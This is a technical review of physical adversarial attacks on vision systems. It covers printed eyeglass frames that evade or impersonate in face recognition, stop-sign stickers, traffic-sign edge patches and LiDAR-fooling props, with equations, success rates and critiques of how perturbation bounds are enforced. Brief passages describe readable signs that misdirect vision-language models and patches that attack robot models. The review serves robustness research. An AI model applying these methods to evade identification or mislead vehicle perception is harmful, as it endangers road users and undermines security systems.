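$X$ is a set of photographs of the wearer, and NPS is a score that penalises colours the printer can't reproduce. TV stands for total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

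$$\mathrm{TV}(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

Total variation is zero on a frame of one colour, low on a frame with a few broad patches and high on one covered in speckle. The attack started from a solid colour such as yellow and ran for at most 300 steps. At each step the program shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, because glasses move on the nose.

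Three of the authors wore the eyeglass frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair to print. They stood at a fixed distance from a camera in a room without outside windows and moved their heads slightly. One network was trained to recognize ten people and the other 143. "Escaped" is the share of photographs in which the network failed to identify the wearer, and the last two columns cover separate attempts to pass as a particular person.

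| Network | Wearer | Escaped | Target | Identified as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Third author | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% |
| 10 people | Second author | 97.2% | First author | 88.0% |
| 10 people | First author | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% |
| 143 people | Third author | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% |
| 143 people | Second author | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% |
| 143 people | First author | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% |

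Against the smaller network, the first author never escaped recognition with the standard frames. He needed a larger pair, which covered 10% of the image. Sharif and colleagues concede that this pair was more conspicuous, which means they relaxed the limit on how noticeable the frames could be to make the attack work.

Both networks identified the wearers correctly in every unaltered photograph, but those photographs showed them without glasses. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) later reported that harmless glasses alone caused two similar networks to misidentify people in 7.8% and 26.9% of attempts. After the researchers retrained the networks on faces with glasses, the 2016 method's average escape rate was 61%, compared with 96% in the original experiment. The wearers also moved their heads more in the later test, which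 may explain part of the fall.

In 2016 the group did not test whether the frames looked normal. They wrote that inconspicuousness is subjective and that only studies with people could measure it adequately, and they left those studies to future work.

Eykholt and colleagues applied similar reasoning to road signs. Drivers are used to graffiti and tend to ignore it, so a mask shaped like graffiti can use strong colours without looking suspicious. To decide where to put the mask, they first computed an attack over the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the change on the few areas where the classifier is most sensitive. They then placed the mask over those areas and recomputed the pattern with an L2 penalty. The method still penalizes distance from the original sign but sets no maximum, and the finished stickers were plain black and white.

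On a real stop sign, the stickers made one classifier misidentify it as the attackers' chosen sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Against a second classifier, stickers worked in 80% of the stationary conditions and 87.5% of the frames. These are strong results for a few stickers, but the argument that people would overlook them is weaker because it rests on a photograph of a vandalized stop sign, not on a test with drivers.

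### Limiting the style

A mask only restricts where the pattern can appear, so researchers can also require the pattern to resemble its surroundings or a reference texture. Ji, Hu and colleagues (*The Outline of Deception*, 2025) do this for traffic signs. They confine the pattern to a thin ring around the sign's edge, because drivers look at the number or arrow in the middle. They also argue that earlier patches designed to resemble graffiti look natural on their own but out of place on a sign.

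The ring's width is 4% of the image's shorter side, and it covers on average less than 10% of the pixels. A neural network fills it in, starting from an average of texture samples taken from the same part of the sign. The optimisation adjusts that network's weights to minimise

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{colour}} + g(\Delta E)\,\lambda_2 L_{\text{texture}}$$

The first term is the classifier's score for the correct sign, averaged over random rotations, sizes and lighting. The colour term includes a charge for the CIELAB difference $\Delta E$ between the average colour of the patch and that of its surroundings, but only for the part above 12. The factor $g$ switches the texture term on once the colours are close enough:

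$$g(\Delta E) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(12 - \Delta E)}}$$

The factor is about 0.02 at a difference of 13, 0.5 at 12, and about 0.98 at 11. The idea is that people don't notice texture until the colours roughly match.

The texture term compares what an image-recognition network detects in the patch and in the surrounding sign. If $F_{ik}$ is the response of feature $i$ at position $k$, the program computes, up to a constant,

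$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

A Gram matrix is a table that records how strongly features occur together, but not where they occur, so moving a rust stain from the left of the ring to the right hardly changes it. Other terms compare the coarseness of the two patterns and penalise differences between neighbouring pixels.

All the style limits are penalties, so a strong enough attack can outweigh them. The colour limit is loose, since people can easily see a difference of 12. It also compares only averages, so a patch of equally wide light and dark stripes with lightness 70 and 30 would match an even grey with lightness 50 perfectly. Only the texture terms would penalise the stripes.

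The best success rates on image files were between 80% and 92% against four sign classifiers. For the physical test, Ji and colleagues selected the patterns that had transferred best between classifiers, printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. The attack fooled the classifier it was computed for in 78.3% of cases and the other three in 43% to 52%. All four classifiers recognised the unaltered prints.

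Ji and colleagues judged stealth by comparing each altered image with the original. One of their measures, SSIM, compares local structure and reaches 1 for identical images. Their edge patches scored 0.929, but Google's unrestricted patch scored 0.959, probably because it was small. It was a garish square of 24 by 24 pixels in an image of 128 by 128, or 3.5% of the area, so it had little effect on an average over the whole image. An attack that darkens part of the sign with a shadow scored only 0.818 and had by far the largest reported pixel change, though shadows fall on real signs every day. These scores measure closeness to the original, which plausibility was supposed to replace as the requirement. The group plans to test people's perception in future work.

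### Limiting the search to what a generative model can make

Sharif and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2018 work. They had tried symmetrical patterns, fixed colour channels and smoothness, but none of these reliably produced convincing glasses. They decided they couldn't express inconspicuousness mathematically and could only specify it through examples.

They collected 8,340 usable pictures of real frames from the web and trained two networks on their colours and textures. A generator turned 25 random numbers into a picture of frames, and a discriminator learned to tell generated frames from real ones. This arrangement is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Once the generator produced realistic frames, they trained it further to fool a face-recognition network as well. At each step the program computed two directions for changing the picture, $d_{\text{real}}$ to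 convince the discriminator and $d_{\text{fool}}$ to mislead the face recogniser, scaled them to the same length and followed

$$\kappa\, d_{\text{real}} + (1-\kappa)\, d_{\text{fool}}$$

A larger $\kappa$ puts more weight on realism. The attacker optimises the generator's weights, so the generator can drift away from realistic designs. When Sharif and colleagues trained one generator to work for many people, for example, it began to produce conspicuous patterns that no longer resembled real glasses. They got better results by grouping similar faces and training a generator for each group.

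In physical tests with three wearers and four networks, the new frames prevented identification in an average of 97% of video frames, compared with 67% for the 2016 method. For impersonation, the averages were 70% and 31%, but these exclude targets the researchers abandoned, up to three per test. In a rating study, participants also mistook the new frames for real designs more often than they did the old ones. Capping the size of the old method's changes did not make its frames more convincing, which is direct evidence that closeness in a norm doesn't guarantee plausibility.

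Freezing the generator prevents this kind of drift. *OBJVanish* uses a frozen model that turns text into 3D objects, and searches for descriptions from which the model generates pedestrians that LiDAR detectors miss. Each of the 728 possible descriptions combines one of 7 verbs, 13 objects and 8 positions, such as a person pushing a wheelchair in front of the body.

Words can't change by small steps, so the search works on the lists of numbers that the model's text encoder assigns to the prompts. If $E_i$ is the list for prompt $i$, the model receives the blend

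$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{728} w_i E_i$$

The optimisation adjusts the weights $w_i$ through separate scores for verbs, objects and positions. It uses a function that favours picking one option over mixing several. The loss is the detector's highest confidence in any box that sufficiently overlaps the pedestrian. The gradient passes back from the detector through the simulated scan and the 3D model to the weights.

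The model can still generate an object that nobody could buy, and printing one at human size would be expensive. The researchers therefore collected 13 real props, including an umbrella, a guitar case and a swimming ring, and arranged them to approximate the generated shape. Six detectors, tested with a 128-beam LiDAR on a stationary car, missed people carrying these props in 81.6% to 90.6% of cases.

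Much of this effect comes from carrying something bulky. Randomly chosen prompts fooled the six detectors 71.0% of the time on average, and optimised prompts did so 87.7% of the time. This is arguably the more worrying finding for road safety, since pedestrians carry umbrellas and boxes without meaning to fool a detector.

The paper claims that its objects are stealthier than deformed meshes but doesn't measure this or test it with viewers. Everyday objects can also be combined into an implausible scene. For example, the word lists allow a person hugging a wheelchair above the head.

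### The problem of definition

Critics can point out that each of these groups means something different by "plausible". Eykholt and colleagues appeal to familiar graffiti, Ji and colleagues to image-similarity scores, and *OBJVanish* to its props being real things. Their success rates are therefore not comparable. Plausibility also depends on the setting. For example, a swimming ring that looks normal near a beach would attract attention in a business district.

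Without an original, researchers also can't assume that the correct label has stayed the same. Sharif and colleagues faced this problem when they generated handwritten digits from scratch. They produced 600,000 images, kept the 8.34% that a classifier got wrong, and then kept the tenth of those that scored best on realism and on the classifier's own probability for the correct digit, which left 5,004. An automatic filter, not a human reader, decided which images people could probably read. The group declined to compare this attack with earlier ones because, unlike theirs, those try to stay close to an original.

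The lack of a definition of plausibility matters most for defence. The guarantee that Mądry and colleagues aim for requires an exact set $S$ of permitted changes, but no calculation shows whether a sign would look ordinary to every driver. A discriminator can't determine this either, because an attacker can fool it.

This objection applies only partly to masks. A defender can define $S$ as every possible pattern in a square of 24 by 24 pixels, at any of the 11,025 positions where the square fits in a 128 by 128 image. The set is enormous but exactly defined, and it includes every sticker of that size, plausible or not. Style and generative limits don't give the defender a comparably exact set.

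Researchers who start from realistic threats reply that attackers don't have to stay within the set of changes a defender finds convenient. A guarantee against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel doesn't cover a sticker. Some attacks don't need to resemble an unaltered object. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) misdirected vision-language models with plainly readable signs. The attacks succeeded in up to 95.5% of cases in simulated tasks and over 87% on a real robotic vehicle.

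This reply is convincing about which attacks deserve study, but researchers still need to measure plausibility. The 2018 glasses show that they can do so by mixing altered objects with ordinary ones and asking people which are which. They can also use a generator to supply varied attacks for training a defence, as Sharif and colleagues suggest, although this gives no guarantee against attacks the generator never produces. A fair test of a plausible attack also needs a plausible control, which is an ordinary pair of glasses for adversarial glasses and the same person carrying a random object for a carefully chosen prop.

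## Whether the bound is enforced by projection or by penalty

Athalye and colleagues first formulate their attack with a limit on how different the altered object may look. They then solve a version that replaces the limit with a penalty, subtracting $\lambda$ times the difference from the attack's score. They explain that this avoids a complex projection.

A projection guarantees that the finished object is within the stated distance, even if a larger change would make the attack stronger. A penalty only discourages larger changes. Many physical attacks rely on penalties alone, including those of Athalye and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Ji and colleagues, and none of their penalties sets a maximum change.

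### A limit of 1

Let $x$ be the size of a change, let the attack's score be $4x$, and let the limit be $x \le 1$. The best permitted $x$ is 1. Projected gradient descent finds it by increasing $x$ in steps and clipping any value above 1 back to 1.

Suppose a penalty of $\lambda x^2$ replaces the limit. The attack then maximises $4x - \lambda x^2$, whose slope $4 - 2\lambda x$ is zero at $x = 2/\lambda$. A hinge penalty applies only to the excess over the limit, so the attack maximises $4x - \lambda \max(0, x-1)$. Above $x = 1$, each unit of change raises the first term by 4 and the penalty by $\lambda$.

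| $\lambda$ | Result with $\lambda x^2$ | Result with the hinge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | grows without end |
| 2 | 1 | grows without end |
| 4 | 0.5 | every value from 1 upwards scores the same |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1 |

The squared penalty exceeds the limit at $\lambda = 1$, uses only half the allowance at $\lambda = 4$, and meets the limit only at $\lambda = 2$. The hinge stops exactly at the limit for any $\lambda$ above 4 and exceeds it for any $\lambda$ below 4. These values of $\lambda$ depend on how steeply the score rises. If the score were $40x$, perhaps because the model was easier to fool, the projection would still give $x = 1$, but the squared penalty with $\lambda = 2$ would give $x = 10$, and the hinge would need a $\lambda$ above 40.

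Sometimes no value of $\lambda$ gives the solution to the constrained problem. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise fixed penalties in neural network training, but their counterexample also applies to attacks. It minimises $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit, say 0.5. The solution is $x = \pi/6$, or about 0.52. The penalised version minimises $\cos x + c \sin x$. It gives $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit, for any $c$ below 1, and $x = 0$ for any $c$ above 1.

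Suppose $\cos x$ is the model's confidence in the correct label and $\sin x$ is the visible change. Small values of $x$ barely lower the confidence, while larger ones lower it quickly. The attack therefore makes the largest possible change if the penalty on visible change has a small coefficient, and no change if the coefficient is large. A hinge penalty on the excess over 0.5 solves this example for any coefficient above about 1.73. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties, which apply only when the bound is violated, from their criticism.

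### Distances without a projection formula

The simple projections for L2 and L∞ bounds work because each number in the file counts equally, but after rendering, some numbers count more than others. For example, a texture might have two cells of paint, with cell A filling four pixels in the rendered picture and cell B filling one. If the attack changes the cells by $a$ and $b$, the L2 distance between the original and altered pictures is $\sqrt{4a^2 + b^2}$. With a bound of 0.2, the permitted values of $a$ and $b$ form an ellipse instead of a circle.

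An attack that proposes a change of 0.2 in both cells has a distance of 0.447. *Frame the adversary* (2026) derives the nearest permitted change for bounds of this shape:

$$\delta' = (I + 2\mu M)^{-1}\delta$$

Here $M$ holds the weights, 4 and 1, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A program finds by trial the multiplier $\mu$ that makes the result just meet the bound. It is about 0.22, which gives changes of 0.072 in A and 0.139 in B. The change in A is reduced more because A is more visible. Shrinking both changes equally would give 0.089 in each, which also meets the bound but lies further from the proposed change.

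Projection is harder for a real texture than for two cells in one view, because a texture can have hundreds of thousands of colour values and $M$ changes with every viewpoint. Once the bound applies to an average over many views, the permitted set is generally no longer an ellipsoid, and converting colours to CIELAB distorts its shape further. With LPIPS, the network-based distance, the set may also be non-convex, so a picture halfway between two permitted ones may not be permitted. Laidlaw and colleagues say this is why exact projection is difficult.

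Recent attacks on other kinds of data handle the problem similarly. *ARMOR++* (2026), which attacks detectors of faked images, clips each pixel to an L∞ bound but enforces a minimum SSIM score only through a penalty. The obstacle is that SSIM lacks a projection formula. *ARMOR++* cites SSIM's nonlinearity instead, but the L2 norm is also nonlinear and has such a formula.

*Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) covers a case closer to physical objects. The attacker alters the weights of a neural network that stores a signal, but the limit applies to the signal the network outputs. The attack penalises violations after each step, removes the part of its gradient that would most increase the deviation, and imposes a hard limit on the finished result. An attacker could use the same method on a network that stores an object's colours, like the one Huang and colleagues adjust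 in TT3D.

### Choosing λ

Xiao and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by binary search, with five rounds of 1,000 iterations for each finished mesh. A search of this kind normally raises $\lambda$ after a successful attack, to test whether a smaller change would also work, and lowers it after a failure. They did not set a target distance.

With a penalty, the size of the change depends on how hard the task is. When Xiao and colleagues recoloured objects to fool the DenseNet classifier, the typical colour change was 0.0038 for the easiest wrong label and 0.026 for the hardest, almost seven times as large. The success rates were similar, at 100% and 98.6%. Under a fixed bound, the harder labels might have lowered the success rate instead of increasing the change. Their colour penalty measures only differences between neighbouring pixels of the rendered picture, so repainting the whole object evenly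 would have added very little to the penalty.

Athalye and colleagues say they kept the smallest of four preset values of $\lambda$ that still reached about 90% success. This rule is backwards for their formula, in which a larger $\lambda$ means a tighter constraint.

The wording may come from an older attack that they cite as their model. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the constant in front of the attack's term instead of the distance:

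$$\min_\delta \; d(x + \delta, x) + c\, f(x + \delta)$$

Here $f$ falls to zero or below once the attack succeeds. In this form a small $c$ gives a small change, so it makes sense to choose the smallest $c$ that works. Carlini and Wagner find it by binary search, and report that the result was within 30% of the best they could find in 98% of cases. If Athalye and colleagues followed the same procedure, they actually kept the largest $\lambda$, and their textures are closer to the originals than the stated rule implies. It is unclear from their description which they did. Their average success rate of 83.4% also suggests that for some pairs none of the four values reached 90%.

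An algorithm can instead adjust $\lambda$ while the attack runs:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(d - \varepsilon)\big)$$

The penalty weight increases while the object's distance from the original exceeds $\varepsilon$ and decreases while the distance is below $\varepsilon$. The researcher has to choose the step size $\eta$, but the problem still includes the bound $\varepsilon$.

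Ramirez and colleagues compared an adjustable penalty coefficient $\lambda$ with fixed ones by training a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. They tried 20 fixed coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for adjusting $\lambda$, 15 of the runs reached the target. They concede that a finer search might have found a fixed coefficient that worked, but each attempt requires a full training run. Adjusting $\lambda$ added about 5% to the running time.

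The adjustable version has its own weakness. In the example with a limit of 1, $\lambda$ keeps rising while $x$ is above 1, passes 4, pushes $x$ below 1 and then falls again, so the two can circle the answer without settling. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) uses an augmented Lagrangian, which combines the adjustable term with a squared penalty that pulls the attack towards the limit even while $\lambda$ is far from the right value. For $x$ above 1, the score could be

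$$4x - \lambda(x-1) - (x-1)^2$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the best $x$ is 3, which exceeds the limit by 2. The method raises $\lambda$ by twice the excess, to 4, and the best $x$ is then 1, which is the limit. A real attack takes many such updates and may still end slightly outside the bound, so the result needs a final check.

### Two attacks with the same LPIPS bound

Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks for the same bound on LPIPS distance, which allows a direct comparison of projection and penalty. Perceptual projected gradient descent projects after every step, while the Lagrangian perceptual attack uses a penalty and projects once, at the end.

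Perceptual PGD has to work out which direction to step in as well as how to project. A step of a given length in pixel values may change the LPIPS distance a great deal or hardly at all. The attack therefore treats both the model's loss and the LPIPS features as linear near the current picture, and solves

$$\max_\delta \; g^\top \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|J\delta\|_2 \le \eta$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss, $J$ records how fast each feature changes with each pixel value, and $\eta$ is the step's size in LPIPS distance. The solution points along $(J^\top J)^{-1} g$. For the two cells of paint, $J^\top J$ has the entries 4 and 1. If both cells help the attack equally, the step changes the less visible cell B four times as much as A.

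For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $J^\top J$ would be a 150,528 by 150,528 matrix, which is far too large to invert. The conjugate gradient method can instead solve $J^\top J\delta = g$ approximately. It needs only products of $J^\top J$ with vectors, and each product takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Laidlaw and colleagues stop after five iterations, take the step and, if the image then exceeds the bound, project it back approximately.

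The Lagrangian attack maximises

$$L - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x', x) - \varepsilon\big)$$

where $L$ is the model's highest score for any wrong label minus its score for the right one. This is the hinge penalty again, so moving within the bound is free. The attack starts with $\lambda = 0.01$ and runs a full round of gradient steps. If the picture ends outside the bound, it multiplies $\lambda$ by ten and runs another round, for five rounds in all, so $\lambda$ can reach 100. The steps shrink during each round from $\varepsilon$ to a tenth of $\varepsilon$, measured in LPIPS distance. If the final picture is still outside, the attack projects it.

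The Lagrangian attack is much stronger than perceptual PGD. With a bound of 0.5, a perceptually trained network kept only 2.4% accuracy against the Lagrangian attack, compared with 29.2% against perceptual PGD. But the Lagrangian attack's changes are easier to see at the same bound. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people an original and an altered picture one after the other and asked if they differed. The table gives each attack's success rate against networks trained to resist that attack.

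| Attack and bound | Viewers who saw a difference | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual PGD, 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% |
| Perceptual PGD, 1.0 | 25% | 91.8% |
| Lagrangian, 0.25 | 14% | 76.5% |
| Lagrangian, 0.5 | 27% | 98.4% |

At equal bounds of 0.5, the Lagrangian attack leads perceptual PGD by 30 percentage points. When viewers notice a difference in about 26% of pairs for both attacks, it leads by about 7 points. Viewers also reported a difference in 4.1% of identical pairs, so the 9% for perceptual PGD is not far above the rate for identical pairs.

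Liang and colleagues later ran both attacks on 5,000 validation photographs with the bound at 0.5. They also tested Fast-LPA, the quicker version of the Lagrangian attack that Laidlaw and colleagues use for training. Fast-LPA raises $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 within a single round and omits the final projection. Their own method, PWCF, uses a general-purpose solver for constrained optimisation. The solver tracks the violation and normally stops only when both the violation and the remaining room for improvement are small. All the attacks in the table maximise the same loss, the margin between the best wrong label and the right one.

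| Attack | Ended outside the bound | Successful and inside the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-LPA | 41.6% | 56.8% |
| Lagrangian | 0% | 97.0% |
| Perceptual PGD | 0% | 38.5% |
| PWCF | 0% | 100% |

In a separate test, Liang and colleagues found a successful attack on each of 85 pictures at an LPIPS distance far below 0.5. Perceptual PGD's low score therefore reflects a weak search, and a researcher who relied on it would have judged the network much safer than it was. PWCF is the most reliable, but it can be slow. On ordinary norm bounds, it took about ten times as long as a standard projected attack.

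Projecting at every step is therefore not necessarily the best way to find an attack within a bound. The Lagrangian attack can pass through images outside the bound before reaching one within it. Its penalty does most to shrink the perturbation, and a final projection ensures that the result meets the bound.

Omitting that last projection can change a study's conclusions. Laidlaw and colleagues trained networks on small photographs with and without it, then measured the share of pictures each network classified correctly under all of four kinds of attack. Training without the projection at a stated bound of 0.5 gave 21.9%. Adding the projection reduced this to 5.8%, about the same as the 4.9% from training without it at a bound of 0.4. They conclude that the unprojected attacks had used a larger bound than the stated one. The larger bound helped the training, but they note that the same attacks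 would be unsuitable for measuring robustness.

### Moving back towards the original

The simplest way to bring an altered object back inside a bound is to undo part of the change. If $x$ is the original and $\tilde{x}$ the altered version, every point on the line between them has the form

$$x + \alpha(\tilde{x} - x)$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0$ the object is the original, and at $\alpha = 1$ it has the full change. The bisection method looks for the largest $\alpha$ that meets the bound by repeatedly halving an interval.

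Suppose the distance along the line is $0.9\alpha^2$ and the bound is 0.4. The distance equals the bound at $\alpha = \sqrt{0.4/0.9}$, or about 0.667. The program starts by testing the midpoint of the interval from 0 to 1.

| Step | $\alpha$ tested | Distance | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.225, inside | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.506, outside | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.352, inside | 0.625 to 0.75 |
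| 4 | 0.6875 | 0.425, outside | 0.625 to 0.6875 |
| 5 | 0.65625 | 0.388, inside | 0.65625 to 0.6875 |

After ten steps the interval is about 0.001 wide. Its lower end has always passed the test and its upper end has always failed, so the program must return the lower end. Laidlaw and colleagues' published algorithm also runs ten steps but returns the last midpoint it tested, whether or not that point passed. In this example the tenth midpoint is 0.66699, with a distance of 0.4004, so the "projected" object is slightly outside the bound. Returning the lower end, 0.66602, which has a distance of 0.3992, avoids this error without extra computation.

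Bisection gives a result that meets the bound but is usually not the nearest permitted point. For the two cells of paint, moving back along the line gives 0.089 in each cell, but the nearest permitted change is 0.072 and 0.139. Bisection undoes the same share of every change, including changes that nobody would see. The nearest point always lies on the line only when the permitted set is a ball around the original, as under an L2 bound on the file's own numbers.

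Laidlaw and colleagues also describe a projection based on Newton's method. It finds the direction in which the distance falls fastest, uses the rate of fall to estimate how far to move to reach the bound, and adds an overshoot of 0.01. It repeats this until the picture is within the bound. In the example, it goes from $\alpha = 1$ to 0.717 and then to 0.661, where the distance is 0.393. With many pixels, it can leave the straight line to the original and undo mainly the most visible changes, so it tends to keep more of the attack. But it can push a colour value outside the valid range, which bisection never does if both endpoints are valid.

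The choice between projection and penalty affects how robust a network appears. The table shows the accuracy of one perceptually trained network under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. In the last two columns, the attacked network was also used to compute the LPIPS distance, and the bound was 0.25 instead of 0.5.

| Attack | AlexNet distance, bisection | AlexNet distance, Newton | Own distance, bisection | Own distance, Newton |
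|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual PGD | 45.2% | 28.7% | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| Lagrangian | 4.2% | 2.4% | 39.6% | 53.8% |

Newton's method gives the stronger attack with AlexNet's distance but the weaker one with the network's own distance. The paper says in one place that it uses one method throughout, and in another place that it uses the other. The 2.4% in its main results matches the result for Newton's method.

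Any penalised attack on a texture can end with a bisection that scales the change down until it meets a bound. If the distance is an average of L2 differences in red, green and blue values over fixed views, the program can calculate the scale directly, because the distance shrinks in proportion to the change. An object with a distance of 0.5 under a bound of 0.4 keeps 80% of its change. CIELAB distances don't shrink in proportion, so they need the search, which would take about ten more rounds of rendering. Athalye and colleagues could have stated a firm bound with this search. They would then have had to measure the attack's success again, because a texture that has lost part of its change may no longer fool the classifier.

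### Building the limit into the variables

An attacker can also describe the object in such a way that no setting breaks the limit. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) does this for colour values, which must lie between 0 and 1. It replaces each value with

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$$

The values of tanh lie between −1 and 1, so $x'$ stays in range for every $w$. The optimiser adjusts $w$ without projection or a penalty. *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) attributes this substitution to Carlini and Wagner.

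The same method, called reparameterisation, can enforce an L∞ bound. If the bound and the valid range together confine a colour value to between 0.93 and 1, the formula $0.93 + 0.035(\tanh w + 1)$ produces only permitted values. However, the gradient shrinks as the value approaches either limit. The slope of tanh is 1 at $w = 0$ but only about 0.01 at $w = 3$, so a value close to its limit barely moves back even when that would help the attack. Clipping avoids this problem because a clipped value can move back into its interval at the next step.

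Cheng and colleagues name reparameterisation and penalties as the two main ways to keep a reshaped object's mesh physically feasible, and their rooftop attack uses both. The formula for the vertex positions keeps every object the attack can produce within the size limits, while smoothness depends on the penalty's weight.

Masks and frozen generators also work by reparameterisation, although a generator does not bound the distance from an original. Enforcing a perceptual bound this way would require a formula whose outputs all lie within, say, an LPIPS distance of 0.5 from a given picture, and no simple formula does that. Researchers can still build the simpler limits into the variables and limit the perceptual distance with a penalty and a final projection.

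Frank–Wolfe methods avoid projection. At each step they find the permitted point that is best according to the current gradient, then move part of the way towards it. If the permitted set is convex, every point along the way is also permitted. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) notes that this best point has a formula for the L1, L2 and L∞ norms, and finds that improved versions of the method do especially well under L1. Projection is already manageable for these norms, so the method offers little help with LPIPS.

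### When a penalty is enough, and how to check a bound

Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold, such as smoothness, where researchers don't yet know where to set a cap. But when researchers say their objects stay within a distance $\varepsilon$, they have set a requirement, and a penalty weight in the objective doesn't show that the objects meet it. None of the comparisons between projection and penalty described here used manufactured objects, but this point doesn't depend on how the object reaches the model.

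Checking a bound requires the exact distance formula as well as $\varepsilon$. For LPIPS, the formula includes the network, because AlexNet gives distances about twice as large as ResNet-50. For a mesh, it includes the units and whether the limit applies to each vertex or to all vertices together. For a rendered distance, it includes the viewpoints, the lighting, and whether the limit applies to the average view or the worst one.

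The distance from the original should be measured on views that were not used in the optimization, as Athalye and colleagues did when they tested their attack's success. They estimated their penalty at each step from 40 views and reused up to 80% of them in the next step, which saves computation but lets the texture adapt to those views. Ramirez and colleagues similarly warn that a model can meet a requirement on its training data and violate it on new data.

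The results should include the largest distance that any object reached, since the average can meet the bound even when many objects exceed it. An attack should count as successful only if the object fools the model and is within the bound. In the test by Liang and colleagues, Fast-LPA succeeded within the bound on 56.8% of pictures. Counting every picture that fooled the network, regardless of the bound, could have given a rate as high as 98.4%.

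## Whether the bound still holds after printing

A program can confirm that a design file is within its bound, but people and cameras see only the printed object. Printing shifts colours and blurs detail, often changing the design more than the attack did.

Most physical experiments test whether the printed object still fools the model, but not whether it still looks close to the original. Researchers bound the distance $d(x',x)$ between the altered design $x'$ and the original $x$, then count how often the printed version $P(x')$ fools the model. They rarely measure $d(P(x'),P(x))$, the distance between the two designs once both are printed.

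Printing can shrink or enlarge a colour difference. Suppose a mug's design has a red with a CIELAB $a^*$ of 60, and the attack raises it to 66 in places. If the printer can't exceed 40 in that hue, both reds print at 40, which removes both the visible change and the attack. In dark tones, the same printer might print two greys with lightness 20 and 22 as 20 and 25. If printing never enlarges a difference by more than a factor $K$, then $d(P(x'),P(x)) \le K\varepsilon$, but $K$ must be measured for the printer used.

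### What changes between the file and the object

A printer can produce only a limited range of colours, called its gamut, which depends on its inks and the paper. Its software replaces a colour outside the gamut with one on the boundary. A glossy finish adds reflections that move with the lamp and the camera. Fine detail blurs both on the paper and in the photograph. The scanner or camera that measures the print also adds errors, so the measured deviation does not come from the printer alone.

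Shape has survived manufacture fairly well in tests so far, including tests of the printed ε-isometric objects and the full-size LiDAR object. Colour has been more of a problem. *TRAP* (2026), which uses patches to attack robot models that reason in writing before they act, reports that a patch optimised only on a computer generally loses its effect when printed.

### Simulating the errors

One response is to average the attack over simulated printing errors, as Athalye and colleagues did with random colour shifts for their turtle. But much of the error is not random, since a printer that dulls a certain red will dull it on every copy. Simulating this error as random means optimising the attack for errors that never occur.

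*TRAP* instead measures how printing and photography change colours. It uses photographs of a printed board of known colours to train a small neural network that predicts the photographed colour from the requested one. The optimisation passes the patch through this network before pasting it into the scene. This lets the attack choose among colours that will appear in the photograph, though it doesn't extend the range the printer can produce.

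Simulating more conditions does not necessarily help. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) computed patches to hide cars from an aerial detector, with and without simulated rain, fog, snow and similar effects. They conclude that simulating weather weakens the attack, because patches made without it lowered the detector's confidence more in all six comparisons. But their table also shows that patches made with it lowered the detector's average precision more in all six, so whether the simulation helps depends on the measure used.

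### Restricting the design to printable colours

The other response is to keep unprintable colours out of the design. Sharif and colleagues introduced the non-printability score to do this in 2016. They printed a palette, photographed it, and reduced the result to a list $C$ of 30 colours. A pixel's score is the product of its distances to all 30, so it is zero if the pixel matches any of them. The drawback is that a pixel at a distance of 0.7 from every colour on the list scores $0.7^{30}$, or about 0.00002, which is almost as good as a perfect match.

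The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) gives a later form that counts only the nearest printable colour:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(x') = \sum_{p \in x'} \min_{c \in C} \|p - c\|^2$$

If a pixel has red, green and blue values of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and the nearest printable colour is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the pixel adds 0.05 to the score. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) used a score of this kind for a printable patch that hides people from detectors.

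The non-printability score only penalises unprintable colours, so some can remain. It also doesn't measure similarity to the original, so a red mug repainted in a printable green would score zero. The list of printable colours has to match the printer, but Shrestha and colleagues observe that most studies use a generic list instead of one measured on the printer they used.

### A decal limited to one printer's inks

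Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned it. The median difference between the requested and the reproduced colour was 14.4 in CIEDE2000 units, and one colour in twenty was off by more than 24.9. Mean chroma, or vividness, fell from 60.1 to 32.7. They then reduced the measured colours to eight inks and limited the optimiser to these and the colours of a reference design.

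The ink list belongs to a series of five constraint sets, each stricter than the one before:

- Level 0 allows any pixel values.
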